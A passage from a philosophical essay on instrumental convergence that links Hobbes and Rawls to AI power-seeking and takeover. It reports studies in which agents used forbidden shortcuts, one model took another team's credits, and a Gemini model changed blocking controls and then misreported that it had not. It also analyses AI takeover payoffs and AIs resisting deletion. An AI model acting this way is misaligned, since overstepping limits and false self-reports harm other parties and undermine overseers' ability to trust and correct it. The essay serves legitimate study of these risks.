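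When the agents were free to take the shortcut, they took it more often if it helped with the task (17 times) than if it did not (once). But even when it helped, they left it alone in 193 of 210 runs, mostly because the official route worked well enough. When the official route was blocked and the rules forbade the shortcut, they took it in 18 percent of runs. In one such run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took that amount from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 took credits it had no right to, but only as many as the task required, which is far from catastrophic goal pursuit.

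Ambiguous instructions explain only part of this. Vague rules increased the number of shortcuts, and in a small follow-up with two Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced them from 13 of 18 runs to 4. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed from the records that the agent had taken a shortcut to complete its task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 69 of those it had first opened the relevant policy or a similar document. One Gemini model changed the controls that would have stopped its work, then reported that it had avoided bypassing them. The shortcut was permitted in that run and the false report may not have been deliberate, but it shows that a model's account of its conduct can differ from what it does, which is a reason to be cautious about Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o.

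The figure of 5.1 percent does not measure how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because it is an average over conditions that the researchers chose. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none in 168 runs each. Even a model with no cases in 168 independent runs could have a true rate of up to about 2 percent, which would matter if people used it millions of times. A model may also behave better when it suspects a test, though clear signs of suspicion appeared in only 11 runs.

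The tasks were short, and every agent aimed to complete its assigned work. The results therefore support the claim that agents sometimes use forbidden means because they are useful for the task at hand. To test whether agents with very different final goals converge on the same means, researchers would have to vary those goals widely.

### Whether more training makes it worse

If pursuing a goal well leads to seeking power, we might expect a model to seek power more as its developers train it to succeed. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for this trend in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers released copies from many stages of its training. They gave each copy the same 76 written scenarios on topics such as shutdown and deception, and had another model judge whether each answer contained the kind of reasoning Bostrom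 predicts.

After the first stage of training, on example answers, 25 percent of the model's answers contained such reasoning. The share rose to 38 percent after training on preferences between answers. It reached 46 percent early in the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and then fell to 12 percent by the end. For a larger model in the same family, the share started at 36 percent and ended at 22 percent.

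This is evidence against the simple prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom's thesis, because a model solving self-contained problems in mathematics or programming has little use for money, allies or a longer life. Training on projects that last for weeks might have a different effect. The scenarios also tested only what the model wrote, since it had no opportunity to act. Alparslan and colleagues had a second model judge the same answers. The two judges agreed on 88 percent of them at the end of training but only 55 percent at the peak, so the height of the early rise is much less certain than the low rate at the end.

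## Rivals, agreement and domination

How much power an agent needs depends partly on who else wants it. The family with the granary could stop at two guards only because the raiders did not respond by recruiting more men. Hobbes, Rawls and Bostrom all reason from the fact that some things are useful for almost any end. Yet Hobbes concludes that people need a sovereign, Rawls that they would agree on fair principles, and Bostrom that a machine might destroy us. Much of the difference comes from what each assumes about the other agents.

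### Equals without a ruler

Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* by claiming that people are roughly equal. One man may be stronger or quicker than another, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thinks people are even more equal in wisdom, and offers as evidence that everyone is content with his own share of it. His argument depends only on the point about killing, which means that nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else.

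Hobbes argues that people who are roughly equal in ability have equal hopes of getting what they want. Anyone who plants a field or builds a comfortable house can expect others to band together and take it, and the new owners can expect the same. He names three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, distrust makes them attack for safety, and glory makes them attack for reputation.

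Distrust can lead people to fight even when they want neither their neighbors' cattle nor their admiration. A farmer who thinks his neighbor may attack has reason to strike first, because waiting is dangerous. Hobbes calls this "anticipation". The neighbor can reason in the same way about the farmer, even if both would rather be left alone. Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting, just as we call the weather foul when it threatens rain for days. While this condition lasts, people have little reason to farm or build, because they can't be sure of keeping the results.

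Suppose two farmers each have a harvest worth 100, and each one's chance of keeping it is his strength divided by their total. Each unit of strength costs 1. If both have a strength of 10, each has a 1/2 chance. If one raises his strength to 20, his chance rises to 2/3 and his neighbor's falls to 1/3. If the neighbor also raises his to 20, both chances return to 1/2.

| Strength of each farmer | First farmer's chance | First farmer's expected harvest, less costs | Neighbor's |
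|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1/2 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 and 10 | 2/3 | 46.7 | 23.3 |
| 20 and 20 | 1/2 | 30 | 30 |

Each farmer does better with 20 than with 10 whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both stayed at 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Strength is positional here, as power was in the definition Field thinks Hobbes later gave up. With these figures, both farmers stop adding strength at 25, because another unit would cost more than it protects. If each harvest were worth 400, they would stop at 100.

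Joining a small band does not solve the problem. In chapter 17, Hobbes points out that when groups are small, a few extra men on one side can decide a fight, which encourages that side to attack. The farmers could promise each other to stay at 10, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words". In Hobbes's remedy, everyone agrees with everyone else to hand the right to govern himself to one person or assembly. This sovereign can then use their combined strength to keep the peace.

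Suppose the sovereign protects 95 of each farmer's harvest however weak he is, so that only 5 depends on the farmers' own strength. Raising spending on weapons from 10 to 20 still costs 10, but it now saves less than 1. The farmers want safety as much as before, but buying weapons is no longer a sensible way to get it. With so little at stake, the arms race would end with each farmer spending 1.25, which might pay for a lock. Hobbes remarks that people lock their doors and chests even where they know there are laws and armed officers.

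Sovereigns have no one above them to enforce their agreements. Hobbes compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another, because they keep guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbors' countries.

### Fair shares among people who cannot dominate one another

Rawls agreed with Hobbes about the need for enforcement. In *A Theory of Justice*, he says that even people willing to follow fair rules need to know that others will follow them too. A sovereign able to punish is therefore presumably always necessary, though it may seldom have to punish anyone. Rawls calls this "Hobbes's thesis". In his lectures on Hobbes, published posthumously in 2007, he stresses that Hobbes's argument applies to ordinary people as well as wicked ones. Without a government, they can end up at war because none of them can rule out that some of the others want to dominate. On this reading,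 much of the danger in the desire for power comes from people's situation, which a constitution can change.

Rawls also describes the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary, which he calls the circumstances of justice. He takes the idea from David Hume. Resources are moderately scarce, with too little to satisfy everyone but enough to make cooperation worthwhile. People live in the same territory and have different plans. They are similar enough in strength and intelligence that no one can dominate the rest, and the others can block anyone's plans by uniting against him. This equality is close to the rough equality Hobbes describes in *Leviathan*.

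Hobbes's people know how strong they are when they make an agreement. A farmer twice as strong as his neighbor could demand two thirds of a shared stream on the ground that he would probably win a fight over it. Rawls denies that dividing goods according to people's power to threaten is a conception of justice at all. His veil of ignorance removes the threat because nobody behind it knows whether he is the stronger farmer. Once people learn how strong they are, Rawls relies on law and a sense of justice to hold the strong to the agreement.

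Bostrom worries most about a machine that has no sense of justice and might have no equals. In a passage that Sharadin quotes, Bostrom says that a machine calculating the digits of pi might treat people well as long as doing so was the best way to get more digits. If it predicted that destroying humanity would yield more digits, its behavior would change at once.

### What it takes to promote a goal

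Kant, Rawls and the other philosophers on Sharadin's list draw hopeful conclusions from convergent reasons. Sharadin adds in a footnote that the good results they expect may depend on the right political institutions. Hobbes would agree, because in *Leviathan* people obey a sovereign out of a wish for security, and the same wish leads them to attack one another when they have no sovereign.

Sharadin argues that Bostrom's alarming use fails for a different reason. It assumes that seeking extreme resources would promote almost any goal, so Bostrom needs an account of what "promote" means. The natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, but this leaves open what the action should be compared with. The comparison can't be with doing nothing. Sharadin imagines Artie, who will get a job at Princeton only if he does nothing further about his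 application. Doing nothing obviously promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

Sharadin rejects two other standards and concludes that an action promotes a goal only by comparison with a particular alternative. He imagines someone called Brett who, whatever his goals are, is more likely to achieve them by eating people than by eating poison. This gives us reason to fear Brett only if those are his only choices.

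The claim about resources depends on the alternative in the same way:

| An agent with almost any goal does better to seek extreme resources | Is it true? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| rather than none at all | Very plausibly | Only if the agent has no moderate option |
| rather than a moderate amount | Not for many goals | Yes |

Sharadin suggests that we could keep agents out of the dangerous situation by guaranteeing all of them, including artificial ones, a moderate income. If an agent's goal is to buy a stick of gum, a million dollars is no better than one dollar. For open-ended goals, such as calculating pi, he grants for the sake of argument that extreme resources would help. But trying to get them is harder than trying to get a moderate amount, and may fail in worse ways.

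Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. On this view, someone who wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes that goal by counting one more grain, but not by acquiring a warehouse of computers. The view is too narrow if it is the whole account, because it implies that filling the car with fuel would not promote the goal of reaching the coast. Sharadin notes that its defenders usually combine it with a view about probability, so his case depends mainly on the comparison with moderate resources.

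A defender of Bostrom could reply that an agent cannot always safely stay at a moderate amount. The farmer who stays at a strength of 10 when his neighbor has 20 is likely to lose his harvest, whatever he meant to do with it. One dollar is enough for gum only if nobody will steal the dollar, and a guaranteed income depends on the power of whoever guarantees it. Rivals can therefore give agents with modest goals a reason to seek more than a moderate amount, and people who might switch a machine off are its rivals in this sense. Sharadin's argument still counts against the claim that almost any agent has such a reason in almost any situation, because whether an agent has one depends on what its rivals are able and likely to do.

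### Irresistible power

In chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, while explaining why God has a right to rule, Hobbes considers what would happen if people were not roughly equal. By nature, he says, everyone has a right to everything, including ruling everyone else. Nobody can enforce this right, so people lay it aside and set up a sovereign by consent. If some man had been impossible to resist, he would have had no reason not to rule the others as he saw fit. Hobbes concludes that "the dominion of all men adhereth naturally" to those with irresistible power, "by their excellence of power".

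Hume reached a related conclusion about creatures who were rational but too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently but that justice would not restrain us.

Bostrom's worry puts humanity in the position of those creatures. Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* examines whether we would end up there, and separates power to do things from power over other people. When one person dominates another, the other necessarily loses power. But when a researcher grows rich by curing cancer, both the researcher and the patients gain power to do things. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. In that sense, the argument that AI agents will seek power is about power to do things, and it does not directly imply that people will lose power.

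Bales describes three ways in which they might:

- **Domination.** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation.** People can no longer build good lives for themselves.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humanity no longer influences the course of civilization.

If AI systems built a civilization across the galaxy and left Earth to us, we might live well and still have no say in most of what happened.

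A machine might want power over people to use their labor or to stop them from threatening it. Bales observes that both motives apply only in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weak machine could not control us, and a very strong one would have little use for our work and little to fear from us. There may be no such zone, if any machine strong enough to control us would already be too strong to need us. But a machine above the zone could still ruin us by taking land and energy that we need, without giving us any orders. In this way it could be worse than Hobbes's irresistible man, who would at least have "ruled and defended" other people as well as himself.

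Bales thinks the most radical outcomes depend on machines with goals that cover long periods and large regions, and on capabilities for which the existing arguments are speculative. A machine whose only goal was to give good advice about a stock trade in the next minute would have no reason to take over civilization.

### When a takeover is not easy

A machine whose takeover might fail has to compare attempting one with the best it can do peacefully. Suppose it rates its best peaceful plan at 60, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If people gave it more of what it wanted, so that the peaceful plan was worth 90, the chance would have to be above 90 percent. If it also disliked the lying and killing involved, and subtracted 10 for them whether or not it succeeded, even a takeover certain to succeed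 would be no better than the peaceful plan.

The value of success can also fall. A machine that had to destroy most of the world's factories to win might value victory at far less than 100.

None of this is much comfort if takeover is easy. A machine that is sure to succeed can disregard the risk of failure, and if it has many ways to succeed, it can choose one that its rules allow. A rule against lying, for example, will stop it only if every route to power involves lying. Tarsney's result that near-absolute power would tempt most agents applies most directly to such a machine. For weaker machines, we need to know something about their goals and what peace offers them before we can assess catastrophic goal pursuit, the last of Thorstad's three claims.

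### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making peace more attractive. Citing Hobbes, they call the current legal position of AI systems a state of nature. An AI system is the property of its owner, who may delete or retrain it. If a system shares 40 percent of its owner's goals, for example, the owner gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. A system that foresees this has reason to resist, and also to disable the police and the government, because they would help the owner.

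They are mainly concerned with systems strong enough to have some chance of winning such a conflict but not strong enough to be sure of it. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the farmers' problem again, since attacking is better for each side whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein argue that threats of punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only if humans' gains from exploiting AIs are large enough to divide. To make obedience better for AIs than fighting, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of the 5,000 they could get by exploiting AIs that do not resist. To do better than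 they would by leaving AIs alone, humans would have to keep more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met with 5,000 to divide, but not with 3,999. AIs could also doubt that humans would keep honoring the right.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans could then trade computing power for a cure for a disease, for example, and each side would get something it valued more than what it gave up. Over many such deals, they argue, peace would become worth more to both sides than victory. Property would also give AIs something to lose, so fines could deter them.

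With trade, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate, and by attacking if it expects an attack. The law would help by showing AIs what humans intend. But Salib and Goldstein admit that the two sides could not simply sign a contract not to destroy each other, since after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. Courts could enforce the small bargains, but the peace itself would depend on both sides continuing to prefer it, which Hobbes would have thought precarious.

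Trade could also make AIs strong enough that they no longer need to trade. Salib and Goldstein reply that a system that needed only money to become dangerous could probably get it anyway, by persuading people to help or by copying itself across the internet. This is plausible for some systems, but a legal income would still be easier to get than a stolen one. Salib and Goldstein conclude only that giving AIs rights would reduce the danger more often than it would increase it.

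Humans would not need to be better than AIs at anything to trade with them. Suppose a machine can repair a server in an hour, or spend that hour on research worth 1,000 to it. A technician needs ten hours for the same repair and charges 300. The machine gains 700 by hiring her, and the better it becomes at research, the more it gains. The argument fails if the food and energy that keep her alive are worth more to the machine than her repairs, or if the machine has so much computing power that it can do the repair without giving up any research. Salib and Goldstein accept that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate.

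### Whether a bargain needs equals

Salib and Goldstein also give an example of why enemies may prefer a settlement. If war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 percent from fighting. Both do better under any settlement that gives each side more than 40 percent. The second and third rows below extend their example to stronger AIs.

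| AIs' chance of winning | Destroyed by war | AIs expect from war | Humans expect from war | Settlements better for both give humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 95% | 20% | 76 | 4 | 4 to 24 |
| 99.9% | 1% | 98.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 1.1 |

Very unequal sides can therefore strike a bargain as long as fighting would destroy something both could have kept. But the weaker side can expect much worse terms, and if the AIs lost nothing by fighting and gained nothing by trade, they would have no reason to settle.

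Expected changes in strength also make agreement harder. Suppose the sides are equal now, but humans expect the AIs to have a 95 percent chance of winning in ten years. If humans wait, they can get at most 24 by agreement, because the AIs will then prefer war to any settlement that leaves them less than 76. If humans fight now, they can expect 40. The AIs might promise to go on sharing equally, but nobody could hold them to it. Humans would then have a reason to strike first, which is Hobbes's anticipation on a larger scale. Trade could reduce this danger. If it doubled total resources, humans could get up to 48 by waiting, but waiting would be better than fighting now only if the AIs let them have nearly all the benefit of avoiding war.

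Hobbes thought that unequal parties could make agreements. In chapter 17, he says that a sovereign can gain power by conquest, sparing defeated enemies on condition that they obey. The conqueror makes this offer because living subjects are useful to him. In chapter 19, Hobbes argues that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor, or too weak to fight his enemies. A Hobbesian bargain therefore doesn't require rough equality, provided the stronger side would lose something by fighting the weaker side or by managing without it. Equality matters because it makes this dependence mutual and hard to escape. A machine that ran its own factories and power stations might escape its dependence on humans.

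Two other recent proposals rely on more than trade. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) suggests resolving conflicts between AI rights and human safety the way courts resolve conflicts between human rights. This could work well as long as the AIs accept the courts' authority or cannot defy it. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a social contract that would make deleting an AI a crime and give it ownership of the computing resources it needs to exist. She asks why a superintelligent AI would keep such a contract once its rights were secure. One of her answers is that there will probably be several such systems, and the others would join humans to stop any that tried to take over.

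In chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives a similar answer to a "fool" who asks why he should keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes says that nobody can survive without allies, and that a man known to break agreements can't expect anyone to accept him as an ally except by mistake. Several AIs of similar strength could restore this reason for keeping agreements, but mainly among themselves. In chapter 13, the weakest man is dangerous because others in the same danger have a reason to join him. If humans added almost nothing to an alliance's strength, the AIs could keep their agreements with one another and leave us out.
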